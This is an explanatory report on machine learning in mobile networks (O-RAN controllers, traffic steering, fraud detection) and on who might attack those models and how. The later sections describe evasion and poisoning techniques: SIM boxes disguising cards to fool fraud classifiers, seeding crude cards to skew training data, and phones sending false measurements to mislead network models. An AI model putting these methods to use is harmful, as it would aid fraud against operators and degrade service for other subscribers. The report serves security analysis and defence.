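# Attacks on the AI in commercial cellular networks: incentives, attack classes and systematic testing

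## How AI models run parts of a cellular network

A cellular network connects phones and other devices to the telephone system and the internet by radio, through base stations that each cover a limited area. Mobile operators, the companies that run these networks, use machine-learning models trained on past data to make a growing share of routine decisions. Some models choose which base station should serve a phone, some forecast how busy a district will be at a given hour, and some look for calls that resemble fraud. Attackers may profit from misleading such a model, corrupting what it learns or copying it. How much they can achieve depends on where the models run in the network, which data they receive and what they control.

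### From phone to core network

The standards call a phone *user equipment* (UE), a term that also covers cars, electricity meters, home routers and anything else with a cellular connection. A UE exchanges radio signals with a base station, which consists of antennas, a radio unit that converts between radio waves and digital data, and a baseband unit, the computer that encodes and decodes the data. One base station usually runs several *cells*, each the area that one set of antennas covers on one frequency band. In a town, a phone is normally within reach of several cells at once. The base stations and their software form the *radio access network* (RAN). The RAN connects UEs to the *core network*, the operator's central systems, which check that a subscriber may use the network, keep track of where the phone is and pass its traffic on to the internet. The survey *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana,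 Keyela and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of what a customer notices, such as speed and coverage, to the RAN's efficiency.

Running a radio access network (RAN) involves repeatedly making a few kinds of decision. The operator has to decide when to switch a phone to another cell, and to which one. This switch, called a *handover*, is necessary when a phone moves between cells, but a stationary phone may also get better service elsewhere if its own cell is crowded. Each cell also has a fixed stretch of spectrum to share among its connected devices. A *scheduler* in the base station divides it into small blocks of frequency and time and assigns them to devices, typically every millisecond or less. Finally, a cell with hardly any traffic still uses power, so the operator would like to put it to sleep, let neighbouring cells serve its few remaining phones, and wake it before traffic picks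 up. These decisions affect one another, because putting a cell to sleep moves its phones to neighbouring cells, whose schedulers then have less capacity for each device.

Engineers can write fixed rules for all of this, and for a long time they mostly did. Kirana and colleagues argue for learning because load, demand and interference keep changing, and a model that goes on learning can keep adjusting where a rule cannot. 3GPP, which writes the specifications for cellular networks, took up machine learning for energy saving, load balancing and mobility in its Release 18 and extended that work in Release 19, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AI-RAN Reality Check* (2026).

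### O-RAN and its two controllers

Operators of traditional networks have few places to plug in their own AI models. Kirana and colleagues attribute this to each manufacturer having its own hardware, software and protocol between radio unit and baseband unit. An operator that bought one part from a vendor was therefore more or less bound to buy the rest there too. The market is correspondingly concentrated, with the five largest base-station vendors holding a combined share of 93.7%, according to slides from Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator.

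*O-RAN*, a concept from 2018, is an attempt to loosen this. An industry consortium called the O-RAN ALLIANCE publishes its specifications, which are for radio access networks that combine parts from different vendors through open interfaces. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the specifications divide the base station into three units. A radio unit stays at the antenna, a distributed unit does most of the remaining signal processing and the scheduling, and a central unit manages the connections to the phones. The distributed and central units can run as software on general cloud servers.

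O-RAN also adds something that the traditional base station lacked, a *RAN intelligent controller* (RIC), which is a platform for control applications. There are two:

- The *near-real-time RIC* sits at the edge of the network, close to the base stations, and acts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Its applications go by the name of *xApps*. Typical jobs are handover management and the sharing-out of radio resources.
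- The *non-real-time RIC* belongs to the operator's central management system and handles whatever can take longer than 1 second. Its applications are *rApps*, which plan frequencies, save energy, set policies and often look after the training of the models that xApps use.

Third parties can write both kinds, much as outside developers write apps for a phone. In practice, most rApps work on timescales far longer than the 1-second boundary; RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025) gives minutes to hours as typical. For control loops shorter than 10 milliseconds, researchers have proposed a third type, the dApp, which would run directly on the distributed and central units.

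An rApp usually sends a policy to the near-real-time controller over the A1 interface instead of managing individual phones. An xApp then applies the policy device by device, sending commands to the distributed and central units over the E2 interface.

All of this depends on *telemetry*, the measurements that devices and cells report. The base-station units count users, load, throughput and the share of radio blocks in use, and send the figures over E2 to the near-real-time controller. There an xApp writes them to the *shared data layer*, a store that the other xApps read. Slower data, such as fault reports, configuration records and long-run performance counters, goes to the central management system, where the rApps can use it. Some of the telemetry comes from the phone, which measures the signal strength of its own cell and neighboring cells and reports the values, because the base station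 cannot measure reception at the phone's position. The operator therefore bases decisions partly on numbers from equipment it does not own, and keeps many of those numbers in one store that several applications depend on.

### One decision from start to finish

*Traffic steering*, which means moving phones between cells so that each phone gets decent service, shows how the components work together. The O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project that implements the specifications, has published a traffic-steering system of five cooperating xApps. The project's *User's Guide* follows a phone named "Train passenger 2" through the system.

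The operator first sets a policy with a single parameter, a threshold. In the example, the threshold is 5, so the system should hand over any phone whose download speed in its current cell is 5% below what a neighbouring cell would give it.

The monitoring xApp collects measurements from the base stations and writes them into the shared data layer. An anomaly-detection xApp reads the entries for each phone at regular intervals and checks for connection problems. It flags the train passenger's phone and sends a short message with the phone's identity, the time and the measurements that have got worse, here the received signal power and the ratio of signal to interference and noise.

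That message goes to the traffic-steering xApp, which asks a prediction xApp how the phone would fare in each cell within reach. The prediction xApp looks up the recent measurements of the phone and of the cells, assembles them into a list of input values and returns a forecast of download and upload speed for each cell. For the train passenger the forecasts, presumably in bits per second, are these:

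| Cell | Download | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| Current cell | 2,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Neighbour A | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Neighbour B | 5,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

Neighbour A would more than triple the upload speed, but the policy covers only download speed, so the traffic-steering xApp rejects A. Neighbour B offers two and a half times the current download speed, far above the threshold. The xApp sends a handover command that names the phone, the old cell and the new one, either directly or through a fifth xApp that specialises in control messages. The base station then moves the phone. The traffic-steering xApp logs whether the command succeeded, but a successful command does not necessarily improve the passenger's connection.

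The project's O-RAN Software Community wiki explains that the anomaly detector and the predictor in this chain are learned models, while the step that orders the handover simply compares numbers. That step does not check the forecasts, so the phone moves even if the predictor's number for neighbour B is wrong.

This software is not a reliable guide to commercial networks. An early release plan from the O-RAN Software Community called for training the prediction model on data from a simulator made by Viavi, a test equipment maker, and using another simulator in place of the base station that receives the handover command. The example is useful because every message in it is public, whereas vendors keep the internal workings of their products private.

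### Training, inference and the decision boundary

A model such as the speed predictor is first trained and then used. In *training*, it processes many examples for which the right answer is known, such as past measurements paired with the speed the phone then got. A procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*, to bring its answers closer to the right ones. *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025) says that training usually stops when the total error falls below a set level. In *inference*, the trained model uses new measurements to produce an answer, and its weights don't change.

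Learning from examples with known answers is called *supervised learning*. Networks also use two other kinds. *AI Testing Framework for Next-G O-RAN Networks* (Tang, Shah and colleagues, 2022) lists *unsupervised learning* for spotting abnormal traffic and *reinforcement learning* for allocating radio resources. In unsupervised learning, the model learns what normal traffic looks like from unlabelled examples. In reinforcement learning, it tries out actions, receives a score for the results and learns to favour the actions that score well. Kirana and colleagues call reinforcement learning the preferred method in O-RAN research.

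Training mostly happens in the central management system, because data from the whole network is collected there, and the operator then installs the model on whichever controller needs it. In a variant called *federated learning*, as Sarikaya and Schott describe it, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes, which a server averages into a common model. This keeps raw data on the phone, but it also means that the phone contributes to the model.

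When a model or a chain of models has to choose between actions, there are inputs for which the choice flips. The *decision boundary* is the dividing line between the inputs that lead to one choice and the inputs that lead to the other. For traffic steering it is easy to write down in terms of the forecasts. If *T*<sub>s</sub> is the predicted download speed in the current cell and *T*<sub>n</sub> the best prediction among the neighbours, then with a threshold of 5% the phone moves when

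*T*<sub>s</sub> < 0.95 × *T*<sub>n</sub>.

With 2.00 million for the current cell, the phone stays if a neighbouring cell has 2.10 million and moves if it has 2.11 million. The train passenger's neighbouring cell has 5 million, far above that threshold, so a small error in the forecast would not change the decision.

The boundary is much harder to describe in terms of the raw measurements, because the forecasts come from a model with a great many weights. Training determines where it falls, and the boundary may run through odd places where training examples were scarce. Tang and colleagues make the related point that training data may not cover all the conditions a network meets in practice.

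There are three main classes of attack on such models. An *evasion attack* alters a trained model's inputs so that it makes wrong decisions, without changing the model. A *poisoning attack* alters the training data or the model itself so that it keeps making wrong decisions. A *confidentiality attack* lets an attacker copy a model or learn about its training data, usually by querying the model. In the train passenger's case, an evasion attack would put false measurements in the shared store at the time of the forecast, while a poisoning attack would put false records in the data the predictor was trained on weeks earlier. A confidentiality attack would give the attacker a working copy of the predictor or reveal whose journeys it was trained on, and need not affect the passenger's connection.

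### Models outside O-RAN

O-RAN gets most of the research attention, partly because its interfaces are public, but other parts of the network use models too. The core network has a standard function for them, the *network data analytics function*. Sarikaya and Schott describe its two parts, one that trains models and one that runs them. The function takes data from the other core functions and from the operator's management systems, including performance figures and alarms, and returns its analyses to them. Operators also run models on call records and messages to catch fraud and block spam, and the input to these models is largely the behaviour of callers and senders.

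Other models work inside the radio link. To aim its signal well, a base station needs to know how the air between it and the phone distorts that signal, so the phone measures the distortion and reports it, which uses some of the link's capacity. A neural network on the phone can compress the report and a matching one at the base station can reconstruct it, or the phone can predict how the distortion will change and report less often. 3GPP has studied both approaches, along with models that choose the direction of radio beams and models that locate phones. Vendors are applying AI to more of the signal processing, and Nokia (2026) lists *channel estimation* (working out the distortion from a known test signal), beam-forming and scheduling among the functions where it now uses AI. Some operators are also starting to use language-model agents in their operations centres.

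### What runs commercially in late 2026

Rakuten Mobile has probably gone furthest in deploying the controllers. In May 2025 its sister company Rakuten Symphony (2025) announced an in-house RIC platform across Rakuten's 4G and 5G network in Japan. In February 2026 Rakuten Symphony (2026) reported that it had completed a nationwide deployment of RIC applications, including third-party rApps. According to the company, some rApps forecast each cell's traffic and act on the forecast without human supervision to save energy. At launch, Rakuten Symphony, which sells the platform, expected it to cut the network's energy use by up to 20%.

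In the United States, AT&T began running a third-party rApp on its live network in July 2025, using Ericsson's automation platform. The platform was still being installed in March 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). Verizon is at a similar stage. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Verizon, Deutsche Telekom, ETSI* (2026) reported on 3 November that Verizon would deploy Ericsson's controller nationwide, and Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller* reported that the first deployments would begin before the end of the year. Verizon has already used some rApps. One, which it wrote itself, moves home-internet devices from 4G to 5G and spares staff from stepping in when a handover fails. Another, from Ericsson, adjusts cell coverage around the clock and raised download throughput by up to 8.9% and upload throughput by up to 8% in the field.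 These results show that the loop runs without a person in it, but because they are a vendor's "up to" figures, they indicate little about the average cell.

Learned radio functions are at an earlier stage of deployment. In September 2026, the Australian operator Optus reported gains on its live network from models that adapt the radio link and predict coverage (Blackman, 2026, *AI-RAN gets real*). In the same article, SK Telecom of South Korea cautions that spreading such functions across equipment from several vendors remains difficult. SK Telecom's own programme was a pilot in August (de Looper, 2026, *Ericsson sole global tech partner in SKT AI-RAN pilot*). By October, Singtel in Singapore had run a live-network trial of AI in the RAN (TelecomTV, 2026, *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)*). Batelco in Bahrain agreed in early November to try out Ericsson's learned scheduler.

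The most ambitious version, which the industry markets as *AI-RAN*, runs the base station's software and other AI programs side by side on graphics processors. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog found that no operator had announced a commercial deployment as of March 2026. In July, Nokia launched what it calls the first commercial platform, but the customer projects it listed in October were still tests. Elisa had run voice, mobile data and video analytics together on the platform in its 5G network in Helsinki, with wider deployment expected in 2027. BT was preparing a trial in Birmingham for 2027. In Deutsche Telekom's laboratory tests, AI-based channel estimation typically raised upload throughput by 10–15%.

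The named cases are still exceptions in the industry. Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel (2026) surveyed 50 large operators between March and May 2026 for *Open Network Index*, in partnership with the equipment maker Dell. Of these, 34% had deployed some form of Open RAN, only 8% had a version that mixes vendors, and most did not yet use AI regularly in the network at scale. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's own article, *Multiple operators are getting their hands dirty deploying O-RAN based networks*, acknowledges that adoption is taking longer than many expected and suggests that rApps and the management platform around them may turn out to be the most important part of O-RAN.

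AI is less established in the faster, near-real-time controller. The applications that AT&T and Verizon describe are rApps, which run on the slower controller, and so are the third-party ones at Rakuten. As recently as July 2026, *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) presented running a model inside an xApp on a live testbed and measuring its performance as unusual. In the Attwood survey, 72% of operators expect to deploy AI in the near-real-time controller, against 58% for the slower one. For now, steering individual phones within a second, as in the train passenger example, appears to be limited to testbeds and simulators, while the traffic steering that Verizon has demonstrated on its live network uses rApps.

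## What attackers can gain from a cellular network

Different parties value a cellular network for different reasons. The operator values it mostly for the revenue from subscriptions and from the fees that other carriers pay to have their calls delivered. A data thief may care only about the subscriber database. An intelligence service wants to know who calls whom, from where, and what they say. A hostile military may be interested in the services that depend on the network, such as emergency calls.

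The victims differ too. Fraud on revenue shows up in the operator's accounts sooner or later, whereas a spy who copies call records takes nothing that the operator will miss. The same goes for the operator's AI models, which AT&T and Ericsson already list as a target "to influence outcomes or steal information" in Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network*, although most successful attacks still exploit simpler things, such as default passwords, according to the GSMA's head of industry security in RCR Wireless' *Powering security, but posing new risks*. (The GSMA is the mobile operators' trade association.)

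### States that spy or prepare disruption

The best-known espionage case is a campaign by Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to the Chinese government. It began in 2019 and went unnoticed until 2024, according to Digital Watch's *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans' data*. The hackers got in through flaws in the routers at the edge of company networks. Cybersecurity Italia's *Salt Typhoon, rischi per le Telco globali e competizione cyber* describes how they also reached the interception equipment that US law requires operators to install so that police can monitor calls and messages. An attacker who controls this equipment can listen in without hacking anyone's phone.

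The hackers obtained only metadata for most of the people affected, meaning the dates, times and recipients of their calls and texts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that they obtained call audio and message content from a much smaller group, many of whom worked in government. A White House official quoted in ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* said the hackers recorded conversations of "very senior" American political figures. Even without audio, attackers can use metadata to identify a person's contacts and choose whom to listen to next.

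The victim counts have grown, but they don't all measure the same thing. In December 2024 the White House reported nine US telecommunications companies (Fortune, 2024). By August 2025 the FBI was reporting about 80 countries and at least 600 notified organisations, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). A notified organisation has not necessarily lost anything, and Cybersecurity Italia, citing FBI officials, gives a lower figure of at least 200 companies actually compromised.

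The intruders were hard to remove, even at T-Mobile, which caught them early. Its security chief and three colleagues searched for months and then physically cut the cable of a compromised system in a data centre near Seattle, according to *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026). There may be other ways in. A bipartisan report from the US House of Representatives says that three Chinese state carriers kept equipment and network links in the country, and ties these footholds to Salt Typhoon (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). The operators billed their customers normally throughout, so their revenue is a poor measure of the damage, most of which fell on the people overheard and their government.

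States may also want to switch a network off. Analysts believe that Volt Typhoon, a second group with Chinese links, is gaining access to critical infrastructure for use in destructive attacks, possibly in a conflict over Taiwan. There is evidence of the access but not of an attack. Accidental outages suggest the harm an attack could do. In September 2025 a faulty upgrade at the Australian operator Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls, and officials linked deaths to the failure.

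### Fraudsters who reroute calls and send scam texts

Call-bypass fraud exploits a price difference. The mobile network that delivers a call from abroad charges a fee per minute, the international termination rate. A call between two local customers costs only the local retail tariff, which can be close to nothing during a promotion. GSMA's *Use of SIM Boxes to bypass interconnect communications* (2023) notes that the fraud exists only where the retail tariff is lower than the termination rate.

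The fraudsters use a *SIM box*, a device that holds many SIM cards and connects internet calls to the mobile network. A dishonest carrier along the route sends the foreign call over the internet to a box in the destination country, which places it as a local call. The fraudsters keep up to X − Y per minute. With invented prices of 10 cents for X and 2 cents for Y, a box with 30 cards, each in use ten hours a day, handles 18,000 minutes and earns them up to $1,440 a day, before the cost of the cards and the internet link.

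The operator loses the termination fee, and GSMA lists several other harms. The person called sees the wrong number, and the call takes longer to connect and sounds worse because it crosses the radio network twice. Police who try to trace the caller find a SIM card in a box instead. Some boxes use more than 32 cards at once, which can fill up a cell and prevent people nearby from making calls, including emergency calls. The operator may then have to pay for extra radio equipment to serve the fraudsters' traffic.

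In July 2026, Bangladesh's regulator also fined four operators after finding 8,682 of their SIM cards in illegal bypass operations. The fines totalled about 86.8 million taka, according to The Financial Express, or roughly 10,000 taka per card. The operators dispute the regulator's finding that they failed to prevent the misuse, Developing Telecoms reported.

SIM boxes are also useful for other crimes because they make a foreign caller look local. Police in Kolkata seized six of them in a case where callers posing as officials kept an elderly engineer under video surveillance for four days and took 30.1 million rupees from him (The Telegraph India's *SIM boxes seized in Bengal*). The Latvian State Police seized 1,200 SIM-box devices and 40,000 SIM cards from a single service that online fraudsters had used.

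Scammers can also reach phones without going through the operator. A *fake base station* is a portable transmitter that poses as a real cell. Nearby phones connect to it, often after it has forced them down to the old 2G standard, in which the phone does not check that the network is genuine. The transmitter then sends texts directly to the phones, bypassing the operator's spam filter. In June 2025 a London court jailed a man for more than a year for driving around the city with such a device in his car. Recipients who fall for the texts lose money, and the operator gets the complaints. A fake base station can also distort the measurements that a network's own models depend on.

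### How much fraud costs

Most of the large figures for telecom fraud losses come from one source, the Communications Fraud Control Association (CFCA) survey, which is run by an industry body. According to TNS, a company that sells fraud protection, the 2025 survey estimated worldwide losses at $41.82 billion, up from $38.95 billion in 2023. For bypass fraud alone, GSMA quotes $4.27 billion from the 2017 survey, while *SigN* (Kouam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) gives $2.7 billion for 2019 and $3.11 billion for 2021.

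These figures are estimates, not sums of recorded losses. In CFCA (2011), 34 respondents reported $2.0 billion in confirmed losses at their own companies, while the headline figure of $40.1 billion was an estimate by experts. Mobileum explains that the 2015 survey asked people in the industry what share of global telecom revenue they believed was lost to fraud, then applied their answers to total revenue. Subex's *Telecom Fraud on the rise* gives the 2021 figure in the same form, as 2.22% of about $1.8 trillion. Such estimates change with total revenue and with respondents' opinions. FICO's *Top Fraud Issues for Telecommunications* reports that 55.7% of respondents to one earlier edition came from Western Europe and North America. That is a poor sample for bypass fraud, which is most common in developing countries.

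The losses investigators establish can be far smaller. In April 2026 Kazakhstan's security service broke up a group that had disguised more than 4 million international calls as local ones, and put the operators' losses at over 15 million tenge, or about $32,700 (The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down Telecom Fraud Group Causing Millions in Losses*). That is less than one US cent per call. Either the gap between international and local rates was tiny or the investigators could prove only part of the loss. I would trust the CFCA totals only as a rough order of magnitude, though one case can't refute a worldwide estimate.

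### SIM cards that imitate people

In the CFCA's 2025 survey, 75% of operators used machine learning or other AI to detect fraud, up from 38% in 2023. The usual way to find SIM boxes is to train a classifier on *call detail records*, the network's log of each call, text or data session with its time, length, cell and the other party's number. A card in a simple SIM box stands out in these records because it makes a great many calls, some in the middle of the night, receives hardly any, and never moves.

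SIM box makers have responded by adding functions that imitate a human customer. The box can call only during the day, cap the number of calls per card, have the cards call and text one another, and send calls for the same person through the same card. To fake movement, the cards are kept together in a *SIM bank*, and a control server links each one over the internet to transmitters in different places at different times, so the card seems to commute in the records.

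Kouam, Viana and Tchana (2024), in *Battle of Wits*, measured how well this works. They reviewed the functions of 94 devices on the market and tested five of them. They then built a simulator around a month of real traffic records from about 21,000 customers of one operator. The records lacked locations, so the researchers gave the customers simulated journeys through Helsinki. They added 50 to 200 fraudulent cards, some undisguised and others imitating human traffic, movement, contacts or all three, and trained four common types of classifier to detect the fraudulent cards.

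Two numbers describe the result. *Precision* is the share of flagged cards that really are fraudulent, and *recall* is the share of fraudulent cards that the detector flags. With 200 fraudulent cards, one day of records and 3% of incoming international calls diverted, the detectors scored as follows:

| Detector | Crude fraud: precision | Crude fraud: recall | Full imitation: precision | Full imitation: recall |
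|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.41 |

With only 50 cards in full imitation, all four detectors caught none and scored zero on both measures. Fifty cards among 21,000 customers give a classifier few examples to learn from, but this cannot fully explain the result, because the same detectors caught at least 94% of 50 crude cards.

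Imitating a person is expensive, though. A card that behaves like a person makes few calls and none at night, so the simulated boxes had to refuse most of the diverted traffic, and Kouam and colleagues conclude that this strategy is profitable only in the long run. Spreading the calls over a very large number of cards, so that each makes few, is cheaper. Faking movement convincingly also takes a lot of hardware. In the simulation, the transmitters travelled between home and work by car with two cards each, so 200 cards would need 100 transmitters. Detectors did better when they used information about movement, and better still when they monitored activity for a week instead of a day.

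The experiment shows that functions already on sale can defeat the kind of detector that researchers had credited with accuracies of up to 99.99%. It used published detection methods rather than an operator's production system, so it doesn't show how much fraud goes undetected in practice. Fraudsters also interfere with the training data. Operators find many fraudulent cards by placing test calls, and some fraudsters deliberately let these calls expose a batch of crude cards. The operator's next model then learns from examples that look nothing like the cards still in use.

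The SigN experiments point to a defence that does not depend on behaviour. Whenever a phone joins the network, the network sends it a challenge that it can answer only with the secret key on its SIM card. If the card is in a distant SIM bank, the challenge and the answer have to travel over the internet. Kouam and colleagues compared 12 phones with 7 SIM-box devices on a 4G test network and found that this step took up to 23 times as long with a remote card. The delays for ordinary phones on a real operator's network were always far shorter, even with a poor signal, and detection was nearly perfect. A fraudster can avoid the delay by putting the cards in the transmitter, but then has to move the transmitter to make them look mobile.

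### Data thieves and extortionists

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, disclosed in April 2025 that intruders had taken data on 23.2 million people, about half the country's population. According to CyberInsider, the intruders had been inside its systems since August 2021 and copied 9.82 gigabytes from the Home Subscriber Server, the database the network uses to authenticate phones.

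These few gigabytes matter more than most customer records. CPO Magazine's *SK Telecom Hit With a Record Data Breach Fine Over Cybersecurity Failures* lists phone numbers, subscriber identity numbers and SIM authentication keys among the stolen data. A SIM card uses its key to answer the network's challenge, so a thief who has the key may be able to make a working copy of the card. The thief could then receive the victim's calls and texts, including the one-time codes that many banks send. Unlike a password, a stolen key can't be changed without a new SIM card, which SK Telecom offered free to every customer.

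South Korea's privacy regulator fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won (about $97 million) over its April data breach, the largest fine it had ever imposed on a single company, according to The Korea Times' *SK Telecom fined $97 mil. over April data breach* (2025). The fine is part of the operator's loss, and equals roughly 5,800 won, or a little over $4, for each person affected. The regulator said the company had been "in a vulnerable state for quite a long time", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Korea's Cyber Regulator Slaps Hefty Fine on SK Telecom* (2025). SK Telecom has since challenged the fine in court, according to a news report that the US trade office, USTR, reproduces.

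None of this shows what the thieves earned. A buyer might use the keys for bank fraud, and a state might use them for surveillance. An extortionist would instead demand money from the operator, and the costs SK Telecom faced indicate how much pressure such a demand could carry. GSMA Intelligence's *Cybersecurity threats will raise the bar for future AI-Native Networks* reports that operators rate ransomware as a serious threat and admit they are poorly prepared for it. They feel confident about their radio and core networks but much less so about their office IT, which attackers often use to get in. At one operator, the attackers entered through an employee email server.

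### Commercial rivals

A company can profit from harming a competitor's network. In January 2019 a British court jailed the hacker Daniel Kaye for attacking Lonestar, a mobile operator in Liberia. A senior official at Cellcom, a competitor, had hired him. Kaye flooded Lonestar's network with traffic from hijacked devices, and in late 2016 the attacks disrupted internet access across the country. Britain's National Crime Agency estimated that Lonestar spent about $600,000 on countermeasures and lost tens of millions of dollars in revenue as customers left.

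Cheating to cut costs is probably more common than sabotage. GSMA says that national and international voice carriers increasingly route calls through SIM boxes, usually via resellers. This lets a carrier undercut honest competitors, and the carrier often does not know, or can claim not to know, that a SIM box is involved. Sometimes an uninvolved operator loses money. If the box uses SIM cards from operator A to reach customers of operator B, A loses money on every minute because it collects only its low retail tariff and owes B a higher fee for delivering the call.

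### Subscribers who want more than they pay for

The simplest way to get more than one pays for is to sign up with no intention of paying. The CFCA survey estimates the losses from this at $4.89 billion in 2025, though this figure has the same weakness as its others. Many of these people want the phone that comes with the contract, and 58% of operators in the survey named handset sales as a significant fraud risk.

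Other customers pay but disguise how they use the network. In August 2015 John Legere, then chief executive of T-Mobile US, announced action against about 3,000 customers who were exceeding their contracts' limits on sharing a phone's connection with other devices. Some were using as much as 2 terabytes a month, and some had installed apps that hid the sharing from the network, deceiving a detector for personal benefit much as SIM-box operators do for money.

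A subscriber could in principle make a phone report false signal measurements to try to get the network's software to move it to a better cell or give it more capacity. The subscriber's gain would be modest, perhaps a smoother video call, and the harm would fall mainly on the other phones in the cell, which share its spectrum.

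## When the AI models become worth attacking

Most people with a motive to attack a cellular network can already do so without attacking its AI. Salt Typhoon got in through flawed routers, and the SK Telecom intruders copied a database. Tang and colleagues nevertheless see "a growing incentive for malicious attackers" to look for weaknesses in the models, because commercial networks are so valuable. They make this claim in one sentence while proposing a testing framework, and don't argue for it.

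The network's value can't support the claim alone. A bank is valuable too, but that gives nobody a reason to attack its thermostats. The argument needs four premises:

1. The network is worth something to the attacker.
2. One of its models decides something the attacker wants decided differently, or holds information the attacker wants.
3. The attacker can reach that model's inputs, training data or outputs.
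4. Going through the model is cheaper, safer or easier to hide than other ways of getting the same thing.

The espionage and fraud cases leave little doubt that networks are worth attacking, but an attacker's interest in a particular AI model depends on what it decides. A fraud classifier decides which SIM cards the operator blocks, and a power-saving model decides which cells stay on. A traffic-steering model decides which cell serves a phone, which can affect which company earns money from that phone when several share a network. A fraudster or spy would gain little from attacking a neural network that compresses a phone's channel reports, though a saboteur might still want to break it.

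The incentive can only be *growing* if operators hand more decisions to models or if the other routes get harder.

### Comparing an attack with its alternatives

Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, observe that real attackers weigh costs against benefits and will use any method that reaches the goal at a price they can afford. A simple formula captures this. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *G* the gain if it does, *C* its cost, *q* the chance of getting caught and *L* the loss that follows. The expected gain is

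*E* = *pG* − *C* − *qL*.

Attacking the model makes sense only if *E* is positive and larger than the *E* of the best alternative. The table applies this test to a fraudster and a state, using invented numbers. The fraudster's are in thousands of dollars a month, and the state's are in millions of dollars, which stand in for political value.

| Attacker and method | *p* | *G* | *C* | *qL* | *E* |
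|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster: replace SIM cards as the operator blocks them | 0.9 | 50 | 20 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 15 |
| Fraudster: disguise the cards from the fraud model | 0.8 | 50 | 25 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 10 |
| State: shut cells down with a stolen password | 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 | 28 |
| State: mislead the model that puts cells to sleep | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 10 |

With these numbers, the fraudster ignores the model and keeps buying cards. Suppose the operator installs a better detector that blocks cards twice as fast, so that replacing them costs 40 instead of 20. Replacement then loses 5 a month, and disguise, which still earns 10, becomes the better choice. If the new detector is also harder to fool, and the chance of a successful disguise drops from 0.8 to 0.5, disguise loses 5 as well and neither option is profitable. A detector that is accurate but easy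 to fool therefore gives fraudsters a reason to attack it.

The state's choice depends on *L*, its loss if the attack is exposed. Using the password is more likely to work, but in this example investigators are also more likely to trace it. The password attack yields 48 − 0.4*L*, and the attack through the model yields 15 − 0.1*L*. The password is therefore the better choice when *L* is below 110, misleading the model is better between 110 and 150, and above 150 neither attack is worthwhile. An attack through the model suits a state that badly wants to stay hidden but is still willing to take some risk.

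### The myopic attacker

An attack's chance of success and the resources it requires depend largely on the attacker's access to the network. The easiest access to get is that of an ordinary subscriber with a phone. Subscribers can observe little about the network beyond the quality of their own service, but they can control what their phones send, including the reported signal strength and channel quality. The network's SIM check identifies the subscription but doesn't verify these reports. O-RAN's security controls cover software and connections inside the network, so they don't prevent false reports either.

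Apruzzese and colleagues built a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can reach, for an attacker in this position. They call the attacker *myopic* because the attacker can't see beyond the phone. Researchers more often assume a *white-box* attacker, who knows a model's internals, or a *black-box* attacker, who sees only its inputs and outputs. In a cellular network, even a black-box attacker usually has to break in first, because the model's outputs stay inside the network.

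The myopic attacker sees neither the model nor its answers. A network function combines the model's answers with other information, such as the behaviour of other phones, and the attacker sees only a change in service that could have many causes. The attacker therefore can't calculate the best way to alter the model's inputs, and has to guess from published papers which measurements such a model probably uses, then alter some of them.

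Guessing can still do harm because of *service-level agreements*, contracts in which an operator promises a quality of service and pays a penalty for falling short. Older agreements mostly covered network availability. Apruzzese and colleagues expect 5G agreements to set targets for individual customers and services, so a model that allocates capacity badly can cost the operator money. Even poor service on the attacker's own phone may be grounds for a complaint to a regulator. The attacker can also legally increase the effect by connecting more phones.

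They tried the idea on six models that they rebuilt from published designs and public datasets:

| The model's task | What the attacker changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate active from background traffic, so that active users get priority | Extra packets and filler data from six devices, about 5% of those on the internal network | Large errors for three devices, small ones for the other three |
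| Predict channel quality from other measurements | Reported signal strength, or the number of packets and bytes sent | Accuracy fell markedly with false signal strength, and not at all with extra packets alone or extra bytes alone |
| Predict channel quality from the last 30 reports | One false report a minute for ten minutes | Errors built up, because each false value affected many later forecasts |
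| Recognise how a radio signal encodes its data | Random noise on part of the signal | Accuracy fell, more for a deep neural network than for a simpler model |
| Divide transmission power among 20 phones by their location | One phone's reported position | That phone gained about 3% in spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of spectrum), while others in its cell lost 3–20% |
| Assign phones to *slices*, shares of the network set aside for one type of service | Day and hour of use | No effect |

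In the power-allocation case, the model gave the correct answer for the positions it received, but one of them was false. Checking the reported positions would help, although Apruzzese and colleagues warn that such checks are resource-intensive and that attackers can sometimes defeat them. Training the model to resist manipulation would not obviously help. For the channel-quality model in the second row, the team found two defences that reduced performance by about 1% at most: training on altered examples and dropping the inputs that the attacker could influence. Both required the researchers to know in advance which inputs the attacker would change. Every attack on the slice-assignment model failed because the model relied on figures that only the operator could alter.

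Operators' own models are trained on private data and may behave differently from these prototypes. The team could not test any 5G equipment with machine learning because none was open to researchers in 2022. In interviews, several operators told the team that the attacks were feasible and the risk was real.

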